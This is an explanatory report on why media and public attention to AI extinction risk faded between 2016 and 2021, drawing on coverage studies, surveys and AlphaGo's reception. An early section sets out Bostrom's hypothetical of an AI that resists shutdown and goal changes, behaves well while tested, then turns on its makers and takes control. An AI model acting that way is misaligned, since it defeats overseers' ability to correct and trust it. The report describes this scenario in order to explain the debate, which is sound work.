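# Why public attention to AI existential risk receded between 2016 and 2021

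## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had long discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) could pose one. In 2014 and 2015 the idea reached a mass audience through a philosopher's book, remarks by famous scientists and entrepreneurs, and an open letter that thousands of people signed. From 2016 to 2021 news about AI kept growing, but public worry shifted to misinformation, biased algorithms, lost jobs, weapons and faked video. Attention to extinction may have fallen outright, or only as a share of a much larger volume of AI news.

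The AI systems of 2014 were narrow, meaning each could do only one kind of task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or ranking search results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every domain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Most of the warnings reflected a fear that someone would build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it.

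Two more terms, salience and framing, come from the study of media and public opinion. The salience of an issue is how readily people think of it and how highly they rank its importance. Salience can fall while opinions stay the same, as when someone tells a pollster that AI is dangerous and then doesn't think about it again for a year. Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out over others. If one reporter presents a driverless-car crash as a failure of regulation and another presents it as a setback on the way to safer roads, their readers will worry about different things.

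### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two of the book's main premises had already appeared in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*.

The argument starts from a capable system with the wrong goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could plan superbly and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on one beach. He intends the thesis to counter the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. Even if there are moral truths, he argues, a machine might plan brilliantly without grasping them.

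The thesis is about what is possible and does not show that engineers would build such a machine. To argue that they would, Bostrom relies on how hard it is to write down a good goal. In an interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Kathleen Miles suggested telling the machine to make people happy. He answered that if happiness means feeling pleasure, the machine might put electrodes into every human brain.

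Such a system would have reasons to resist correction. An agent can do more for its goal if it keeps running than if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since with a new goal it would stop working toward the old one. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its goals so that others can trust its promises, but he expects agents with a very wide range of final goals to have these two aims.

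Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more without humans, who might turn it off and whose bodies contain atoms it could use. Miles asked whether a modest target would help, say 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom thought it wouldn't, because the machine would then try to maximise the probability that it had made exactly that number. It could keep recounting, with ever larger counting equipment, as long as some doubt remained.

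The last step explains why the makers might get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn by watching things fail, but a weak system with a bad goal has reason to behave well while its makers can still shut it down. They would therefore see good behavior in testing whether or not the system was safe. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage reprinted from the book, describes years in which smarter machines do prove safer, with fewer car crashes and fewer stray missiles, until everyone trusts the trend. Then a system grows strong enough to act on its own goal, and the trend reverses. Bostrom named this the treacherous turn, after which nobody can replace the machine or change its goal.

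The claim that there will be no second try depends on one system pulling far ahead, and critics later attacked it on that point. If many systems improved slowly and side by side, no single one could seize control in this way. Bostrom told Miles that he saw danger in that case too, but of a different kind, in which digital workers multiply until humans can no longer earn a living.

Bostrom hedged the book heavily, but newspapers reported little of his caution. He wrote in the preface that he was not claiming a breakthrough was near, and that many of his points were probably wrong. Asked how long the world had, he said in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) that nobody knows, and cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by mid-century.

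### How the argument reached the public

The first widely read warning came out a few months before the book. On 1 May 2014 The Independent published an article by the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, whose name came first in the headline; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The article opened with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas in which Johnny Depp plays a mind that becomes a rogue AI. Dismissing such machines as mere science fiction, the four wrote, could be "our worst mistake in history". They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent word it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply that we will leave the lights on, but they thought humanity was responding to AI in roughly that way.

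The article, one of the first popular statements of the case that AI could cause extinction, also warned of other dangers. The four listed autonomous weapons as a near-term danger and economic upheaval as a medium-term one before they came to superintelligence, where "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Weapons and economic upheaval were among the subjects that later drew attention away from extinction, but at the start, at least, the people raising the alarm did not treat them as rival concerns.

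Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, supplied the phrases that people remembered. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at an MIT conference for the centenary of its aeronautics department, an audience member asked him about AI. He replied that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that in building it "we are summoning the demon" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight.

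Hawking went further on 2 December. When the BBC asked him about an upgrade to his speech software, which involved a basic form of AI, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself faster than humans could evolve (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how great a threat superintelligence would be.

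An open letter released that same month had a very different tone. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group concerned with existential risks, after a conference it held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January; the total number of signers later passed 8,000. The signers included the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress.

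The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signers asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which is alignment in everyday words. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and its closest approach to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". Even so, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced it to trade-press readers as a response to fears of AI "developing beyond human control". The mild wording surely helped the letter attract such a wide range of signers, so the list is poor evidence that the field shared Bostrom's fears. It does show that in early 2015 a researcher could publicly support safety research without embarrassment. Four days after the letter came out,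 Musk announced $10 million for research grants to act on it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. In their announcement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015), the founders described current AI as "impressive but narrow" and expected it to reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task "in the extreme case". They found the possible damage as hard to imagine as the benefit. They wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) copied that wording the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Backers had committed $1 billion, most of which the company did not expect to spend for years. The money drew press attention, and Higginbotham (2015) opened her Fortune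 report, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, with the sum and with AI's uses in self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising.

### Why it was news, and what was missing

Much of the attention to the warnings came from the fame of the people who gave them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to the superhero Iron Man and said that when such a man worries, "the world listens". The Independent's article had four authors, but TechRadar's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, named only Hawking. It also added Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which the article had mentioned only as an example of recent progress. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* compared Musk's warning with the two most frightening news stories of that autumn.

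In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how prestigious outsiders shaped the view of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and questioned how much they knew about the technology. That doubt is reasonable for Hawking, Musk and Gates, but not for Russell, whose claim to expertise was as strong as anyone's. Editors were largely responsible for his name appearing further down the page than theirs.

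Film comparisons made the story easier to tell but also changed it. Rappler, reporting Hawking's words to the BBC, likened his scenario to the *Terminator* series. Bostrom had warned against that comparison. He said that his concern was not specifically about robots and that most of the dangerous goals were not evil in themselves. A realistic catastrophe, he said, would make a bad film, because nothing unusual would happen until everyone was suddenly dead. The *Terminator* comparison got readers' attention, but it was also easier for critics to attack than the argument in Bostrom's book.

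The story gave reporters nothing to follow up. Superintelligent machines did not exist, so there were no products or victims to write about. Musk had suggested oversight without naming an agency or a rule, and the January letter asked for research, so legislatures had no proposal to vote on. Campaigners against autonomous weapons already had a treaty to propose, and the Future of Life Institute took up their cause with a second letter in July 2015. Coverage of extinction risk depended on remarks by famous people, usually prompted by a film release or an interviewer's question.

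### The first rebuttals

Working AI researchers responded quickly, many with irritation. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) collected replies from people who built learning systems. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, an AI start-up in which Musk had invested, denied that superintelligence would appear suddenly or by accident. LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, distinguished intelligence from autonomy, arguing that a system can be very good at a task without having drives of its own. He thought Musk's nuclear comparison was exaggerated, but added that people had misread it.

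George, LeCun and Bengio, whom the magazine also interviewed, all signed the January letter. A person can think safety research is worthwhile and still find talk of demons absurd. But readers who had taken the letter as a warning about runaway machines, and then saw some of its signers scoff at the idea, could understandably have concluded that the experts had changed their minds.

The reply people remembered came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and formerly of Google and Stanford. In February 2015 he said in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a real problem in hundreds of years, but there was no productive way to work on it at the time.

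Ng made two objections, and the second was stronger. The first was that he saw no path from current software to machines that "turn evil", and he doubted that the field was on the way to sentience. Bostrom's argument requires neither malice nor sentience, only competence and a badly chosen goal, so this objection applies to the films but not to his book. The second objection was about timing. If AGI is centuries off and will look nothing like present systems, safety work done now may well be wasted. Ng supported at least the claim that AGI will look different by pointing out that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse, which suggested to him that human learning works quite differently.

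Other evidence from the time also weighs against the view that such AI was centuries away. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs within this century but thought the date very hard to predict. The Mars comparison also assumes, without arguing for it, that the risk from AI would grow gradually, as overpopulation does. Overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, so settlers could respond as it grew. Bostrom argued for starting early because a misaligned superintelligence would leave no such interval. The main disagreement is over whether he was right about that, which the Mars comparison does not address.

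In a rebuttal that Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) excerpted that August, the historian Edward Moore Geist described Bostrom's book as offering "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". He wrote that the idea of machines becoming intelligent enough to gain demonic powers was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and that a field still struggling to produce much intelligence of any kind could not supply it. Bostrom had reasoned about what would follow if such a machine existed, and in 2015 he had no experiment to support his reasoning.

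Geist nevertheless agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously. Ng told his interviewer that he worried less about evil machines than about AI displacing workers much faster than industrialisation had moved people off farms.

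## What news counts and surveys show for 2015 to 2021

The claim that attention to extinction risk receded after 2015 could mean that newspapers ran fewer stories about it (an absolute decline), that such stories made up a smaller share of AI news (a relative decline), or that the risk became less salient to the public. One can happen without the others. If a newspaper prints ten stories about extinction out of a hundred about AI, and a few years later prints ten out of three hundred, its coverage of extinction has declined only in relative terms, though readers could easily think it had dropped the subject.

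The evidence for a relative decline in attention is fairly good. The evidence for an absolute decline is weak, at least up to 2019, and some of it suggests an increase. Public salience is the hardest to judge, because the most detailed survey of the American public in this period was conducted only once.

### Rising worry up to mid-2016

Worry about losing control of AI was still growing in the New York Times in mid-2016. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the more than 3 million articles the newspaper had published since January 1986 and extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. The fear closest to Bostrom's was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with the film *Ex Machina* and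 with Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. The share of AI articles expressing this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. The number of AI articles had also multiplied since 2009, so the number expressing this fear grew faster than the share.

The trend rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control that the workers found in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because there were so few, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another category, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed those errors but missed about two-fifths of the genuine cases. The looser rule adds errors in every decade, so it seems unlikely to have produced the rise by itself. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the workers' labels and ran it over Reddit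 posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear became more common in those posts too.

Even so, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and this balance held as coverage increased sharply after 2009.

If attention declined, it did so after mid-2016. Attention was unusually high in 2015, so a fall in any count that begins that year could partly be a return to normal.

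### Steady numbers in growing coverage

The most useful count for these years comes from a French study, *Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022), which collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms published by 47 American and British news sources from 2015 to 2019. The number of articles per year rose by 163%. Coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in the same sources stayed roughly level, so the growth was specific to AI.

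Crépel and Cardon wanted to know what the critical articles were about. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and trained a classifier on the results. A headline counted as critical if it made a negative point about a machine or program, so "Robots put jobs at risk" counted and "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The classifier picked out 2,091 articles, about 7% of the total, and that percentage changed little over the five years. Crépel and Cardon then grouped these articles by vocabulary:

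| Group of critical articles, 2015 to 2019 | Share |
|---|---|
| Web algorithms, such as Facebook's news feed | 22% |
| Future of AI | 18% |
| Job automation | 14% |
| Killer robots | 11% |
| Facial recognition | 10% |

The "Future of AI" category covers stories about machines that equal or surpass people, or that threaten humanity with extinction. Its 18% share comes to about 376 articles, or 75 a year, and only web algorithms drew more criticism. By comparison, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks made up 6.7% of North American coverage and 9.0% of European coverage in a sample of news about AI's harms. The categories differ too much to establish a trend, but an 18% share does not suggest that the press neglected the subject.

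The 18% is a five-year average, so it doesn't show whether the share fell during that time. Crépel and Cardon call the yearly distribution of their two largest groups fairly stable, which could mean either the number of articles or their share of coverage. The number seems more likely, because their chart's caption refers to numbers of articles and they write of a regular output of stories on both subjects. If so, newspapers ran about as many critical stories on the future of AI in 2019 as in 2015.

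With AI coverage up 163%, a constant number of these articles means their share of it fell by about 60%. If coverage grew by the same number of stories each year, 75 articles a year would have been about 2.3% of AI stories in 2015 and 0.9% in 2019. Their share of critical stories must also have fallen, since critical stories grew roughly in step with AI coverage as a whole.

The French wording could also mean that the group's share stayed stable. In that case, stories about the future of AI more than doubled, with no decline in number or share before 2020. The number of stories did not fall under either reading.

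"Future of AI" is a wider category than extinction, however. It includes a 2016 Express article in which an expert warned that AI could destroy humanity "within decades", and a Guardian article from the same spring in which a historian predicted that AI would create a "useless class" of people. Extinction stories could have become rarer within the category while stories like the Guardian's replaced them. Some apocalyptic warnings were also grouped elsewhere, such as a Daily Star report in the killer-robots group about scientists who wanted a ban to prevent "apocalyptic war". And because the classifier used only headlines, it missed warnings in the text of articles with neutral headlines. Crépel and Cardon do not claim that the critical articles are a representative sample.

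In one count, newspaper coverage of AI existential risk rose from about 2017. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis for English-language articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found more than 2,000 results from 2005 to June 2023. She attributed the rise to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern.

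Keyword counts like this are weak evidence of how much attention a subject gets. Nerlich did not compare her results with the growth of AI news, so they can't show whether the subject's share of that news fell. Her search for "existential risk", a specialist's term, also misses Musk's "biggest existential threat" and Hawking's "end of the human race", so it undercounts the warnings of 2014 and makes the later rise look steeper than it was.

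Nerlich's count also includes articles on other subjects. An article that quotes someone from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contains the phrase because it names their employer. One of the British stories she picks out for 2018 is about a report on the malicious use of AI, to which the centre had contributed. That report was mainly about what people might do with AI, including attacks on computer systems and on politics. Her count still makes it difficult to argue that the press abandoned AI existential risk after 2016, but it supports little more than that.

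General interest in AI may have stopped growing around 2018. The New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo together published the most articles about AI that year and fewer afterwards. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, from Stanford's yearly AI Index, showed Google searches for AI drifting down from early 2018. Mentions of AI in the British and Canadian parliaments also peaked in 2018, but mentions in the US Congress were still rising in 2019. If extinction's share of AI coverage fell mainly because coverage of other AI topics grew, most of that fall probably came before 2019.

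AI risk of any kind was a small subject in these years. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) counted Wall Street Journal articles that contained at least one term for AI and one for risk. In 2016, they made up about one in 320 of the newspaper's articles (0.31%). The share reached 7.70% by 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. A regular reader in 2016 would rarely have seen any concern about AI, and would have seen concern about extinction even less often.

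### Did other worries push extinction out?

One possible explanation for a decline is that attention to one worry crowds out attention to another. If this were true in a simple form, stories about threats to humanity would have become rarer as stories about ethics and bias became more common.

American newspapers departed from that pattern in 2018. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) sampled 399 articles mentioning artificial intelligence from five papers, most of them from the New York Times, published between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics. Ethics came up in 8.1% of the articles from 2017 and 26.8% of those from 2018. Threat, a separate topic, also peaked in 2018.

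The sample is large enough to show the rise in ethics but is a poor guide to threat. The percentages imply about 123 articles for 2017 and 142 for 2018, so ethics went from roughly 10 articles to 38. The sample holds only 10 articles on any topic for 2014, when Hawking and Musk gave their best-known warnings, and only 24 for 2015. A record in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of whether threat had fallen since those warnings. Threat is also a broader label than extinction. The students could record several topics for one article, so ethics could rise without any other topic falling.

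How the articles covered AI may matter more. Chuan and colleagues graded how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings scored highest, while threats to human existence and runaway machines scored low. About 61% of articles focused on a particular event or example, but articles mainly about threat were more likely than others to discuss AI in general terms. That fits the difficulty reporters had from the start with extinction risk, which gave them no product or victim to write about.

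Crépel and Cardon describe a similar divide. In the articles they studied, criticism of algorithms concerns systems already in use and harms such as discrimination, censorship and surveillance. Stories about robots are closer to prophecy, and warn of autonomous machines that people may fail to control. The two kinds of story use different vocabularies and describe different threats, so a newspaper could print more of one without printing less of the other.

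Attention shifted among the newer worries. Critical stories about job automation and killer robots were concentrated in 2017 and 2018, and dropped in 2019. That year, critical stories about facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings of a person made with machine learning) increased sharply. Non-critical articles about both technologies showed the same increase, which suggests that criticism arrives along with general news about a technology.

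The size of these rivals depends heavily on how they are counted. The AI Index used data from GDELT, a project that monitors online news in 65 languages, for the two and a half years from January 2017. Of the articles that mentioned AI, machine learning or deep learning, 17.7% also contained a word such as "job" or "employment". Only 2.4% mentioned bias, and 0.99% mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. The 17.7% figure surely overstates worry about jobs, since it would include a story about a company hiring programmers. The AI Index did not search for extinction, so the data cannot show where it ranked.

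Bias was far more prominent in some English-language outlets. About 55% of the AI articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between 2010 and May 2021 mentioned bias, surveillance, cyber-crime or disinformation, and bias was the most common of the four. The categories did not include loss of control, so the ranking does not show whether any of these newer worries had overtaken fear of runaway machines.

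By 2020 the leading stories about AI ethics were about institutions and products. According to the AI Index (2021), the five that got the most attention were the European Commission's white paper on AI, Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a United Nations ethics committee, the Vatican's plan for AI ethics, and IBM's exit from the facial-recognition business. None was about extinction, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search for ethics news would find stories about extinction only if reporters had treated it as an ethical question.

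### What the public ranked highest

News counts are only a rough guide to what the public thinks. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe questioned 2,000 adults through the polling firm YouGov for the most detailed American survey of the period, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They showed each person five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13 that AI might cause. Respondents rated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

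Respondents thought the most likely problems were data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance, and fake or harmful content online. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering these widely at the time. Respondents thought a middle group was about 7% less likely. This group included driverless cars, bias in hiring, unemployment caused by technology, and value alignment (the survey's term). They thought the last group, bias in criminal justice and critical failures of AI systems, was less likely by a further 5%.

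The survey described value alignment as the danger that AI systems doing jobs might unintentionally go against their users' values, for instance by physically harming people. That sounds more like a workplace accident than Bostrom's scenario. The description of critical failure came closer, since it mentioned accidents in military systems or infrastructure that killed at least 10% of humanity. People rated critical failure about as important as the problems in the middle group, so it ranked low because they doubted it would happen within ten years. Bias in criminal justice, one of the worries supposed to have displaced extinction as a concern, ranked no higher.

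AI also ranked low when Zhang and Dafoe placed it among 15 global risks, including extreme weather, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. People considered harm from AI within ten years to be among the less likely and less severe risks. Harm from synthetic biology received the most similar ratings.

The same people were much gloomier when asked about very capable machines. Zhang and Dafoe defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person, which is close to AGI. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. 34% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible human extinction. Another 26% expected the effect to be good, and 18% said they didn't know.

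Zhang and Dafoe offered two ways to reconcile these answers. The average American may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the damage to come later than the ten years they were asked about. The second explanation fits the 12% better. In either case, a sizeable minority would agree that extinction was possible, while ranking other dangers above it. This ranking indicates low salience, although a survey that lists the dangers cannot show which ones people would have named unprompted.

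Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey cannot show a decline, because they surveyed people only once and there is no matching American survey from 2015. Fast and Horvitz cite a British poll from 2015, reported under the headline that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. That figure is close to the 34% in the 2018 survey, probably by coincidence, since the countries and questions differed. Still, the comparison gives no sign that belief in the danger had collapsed.

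Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether warnings from famous people could change opinion. Respondents who read that an AI arms race between the United States and China could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, along with a quotation from Musk, became slightly less willing to support more American investment in military AI. A similar warning, with a quotation from Hawking about using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation, did not change respondents' views on policy. This suggests that a general appeal on behalf of humanity had little influence by 2018, even when it quoted Hawking, though reading one short text is different from seeing years of headlines.

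The clearest statement that public fears had changed came in September 2021, in *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, from a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project. The panel judged that the public was starting to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears", and that many people were becoming more concerned about discrimination, inequality and the loss or exploitation of labour. It also described recent media coverage as heavily focused on bias, disinformation and deepfakes, with some attention in 2020 shifting to AI's uses in the pandemic.

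The panel claimed only that one set of fears was overtaking another. This agrees with how Americans had ranked privacy and surveillance in a survey three years earlier, but fits less well with the low ranking of biased courts in the same survey. The panel members were specialists who followed the public debate closely, and they welcomed the change, which they described as a broader and more nuanced understanding of AI. They cited Zhang and Dafoe on which groups viewed AI most favourably, but cited no survey to support their claim about fears.

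## AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and how Asia and the West received it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, about ten years earlier than many experts had expected. Tens of millions of people watched. The match greatly increased interest in AI and could have revived the warnings of the previous two years, but the South Korean and Chinese governments responded with plans to build more AI, and much of the Western press treated the result as a scientific milestone.

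### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in the years that followed computers became better at chess than any human. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches, partly by counting pieces. Neither step worked well in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to the enormous number of possible sequences and the difficulty of evaluating a position. Counting stones doesn't help, because they are all alike and the value of each depends on the stones around it.

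AlphaGo tackled both problems with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Its policy network took a board position and gave each possible next move a probability. DeepMind first trained this network on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it could often predict a strong player's move. The network then played against versions of itself, and training raised the probability of moves that led to wins. This second stage, called reinforcement learning, let it improve on the players it had copied.

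The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games and the results of those games. Silver and colleagues reported that the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs even without searching ahead.

During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead using a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves from the current position. The policy network steered the search toward plausible moves, so there were fewer branches to explore. The value network scored positions partway through a game, so the search didn't have to follow each branch to the end. AlphaGo also played some games out with quick, rough moves and combined the results with the value network's estimates. After repeating this process many times, it chose the move it had explored most.

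AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators therefore sometimes mistook its safe moves for errors.

### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but Fan ranked far below Lee, a 33-year-old South Korean with 18 international titles. Lee had been confident of winning 5–0, according to *Reality check*, a Korea Herald editorial published after the match.

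AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one between 9 and 15 March. The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Most professionals would not have considered it. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it creative and unique, and Lee took an unusually long time to reply. One of AlphaGo's creators said the team had no idea what moves the program would come up with.

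Lee won the fourth game after commentators had begun to give up on him. His 78th move, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, surprised even the Chinese champion Gu Li, who called it a "divine move". AlphaGo replied badly while still estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87, and the program then made several very poor moves before resigning. One commentator suspected a known weakness of tree search, which saves time by dropping lines of play that look unpromising and can therefore miss an important one.

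### South Korea's shock

Go has deep roots in South Korea, and Lee was a national hero. After the first defeat, the lead Go reporter of a large Seoul newspaper said the night had been very gloomy and "many people drank alcohol". The following year, South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalled that remark and a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI. The Korea Herald's editorial described a widespread fear that AI would soon replace people in many intellectual jobs.

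*Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews with 22 people about their experience of the match. They talked about AlphaGo as an "other", almost as if it were a person, and feared it might come to threaten human existence. Twenty-two interviews can't show how common this fear was, and people may have felt differently a few months after the match.

On 17 March, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest about $860 million in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* described the plan as largely a response to Lee's defeat, though officials had probably been working on at least part of it before then, since two days is very little time to design such a programme. Park said that the country was "ironically lucky" to have had its "AlphaGo shock", because it had learned the importance of AI "before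 it is too late". She meant that South Korea might miss out on an industry, not that people might lose control of a machine, which was Bostrom's concern. The newspapers shared her worry. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post quoting a report in Nature, described a spate of headlines about the country falling behind.

Park also called AI "the fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that the World Economic Forum had promoted shortly before the match. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, a historian argues that this association increased the match's influence. Officials and companies could easily fit the defeat into an economic story. By 2017 LG Electronics had opened an AI laboratory, and the messaging company Kakao had partnered with the carmaker Hyundai to develop AI. An economist at Hanyang University told the South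 China Morning Post that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase, although officials had paid it little attention before.

### China's audience and its national plan

In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the five games in Seoul drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that most Americans barely noticed them. The 280 million may count many people more than once, since Chinese-language coverage of the first game reached about 60 million viewers, and five audiences that size would total 300 million. Even so, the main English-language broadcast of that game peaked at about 100,000 viewers. Lee's remark about Americans is probably fair for the public but not for the press, because the match made the front page of the New York Times.

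Within weeks of AlphaGo's victory, a Chinese team announced that it would challenge the program by the end of the year, Fortune (2016) reported from an event in Beijing whose title included "AlphaGo War between Man and Machine". That match did not take place in 2016, but in May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old who led the world rankings, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. AlphaGo won all three games, the first by half a point. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), but keen fans followed the moves on virtual boards that websites updated during play, Sixth Tone reported.

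On 20 July 2017, less than two months later, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats had influenced the plan. They compared AlphaGo to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into the space race.

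The comparison exaggerates what one game did. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, agreed that Lee Sedol's defeat was one turning point in how China viewed AI, but showed that the plan built on earlier policies. The government had started its "Internet Plus" programme, which was closely linked to AI, in 2015. It had also listed AI among its main industrial tasks in 2016 and made it a national megaproject in February 2017, three months before Ke Jie's match in Wuzhen. That match therefore cannot have started China's AI policy, though Lee's defeat in Seoul may well have sped it up, since most of these measures came after March 2016.

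Ding considered economic benefit the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI. He also found some Chinese discussion of safety, including a book from the technology company Tencent's research institute that called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls. Many Western readers learned of the 2017 plan through headlines that presented it as the start of a race, such as Axios's about China declaring "AI war" on the United States. Ding's rough index put China's AI capability at the time at about half of America's.

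### Coverage in the West

American science writers mostly described AlphaGo as a milestone. Engelking's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, in Discover magazine, called Go the "white whale" of AI and stressed that experts had not expected the win so soon. *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, published in Scientific American during the match, predicted that people would again ask whether machines might enslave humanity, as in *The Matrix*. But the article was mainly about a debate in New York over whether AI could live up to its promises. Gizmodo joked about the fear of intelligent robots with the word "TERMINATOR!"

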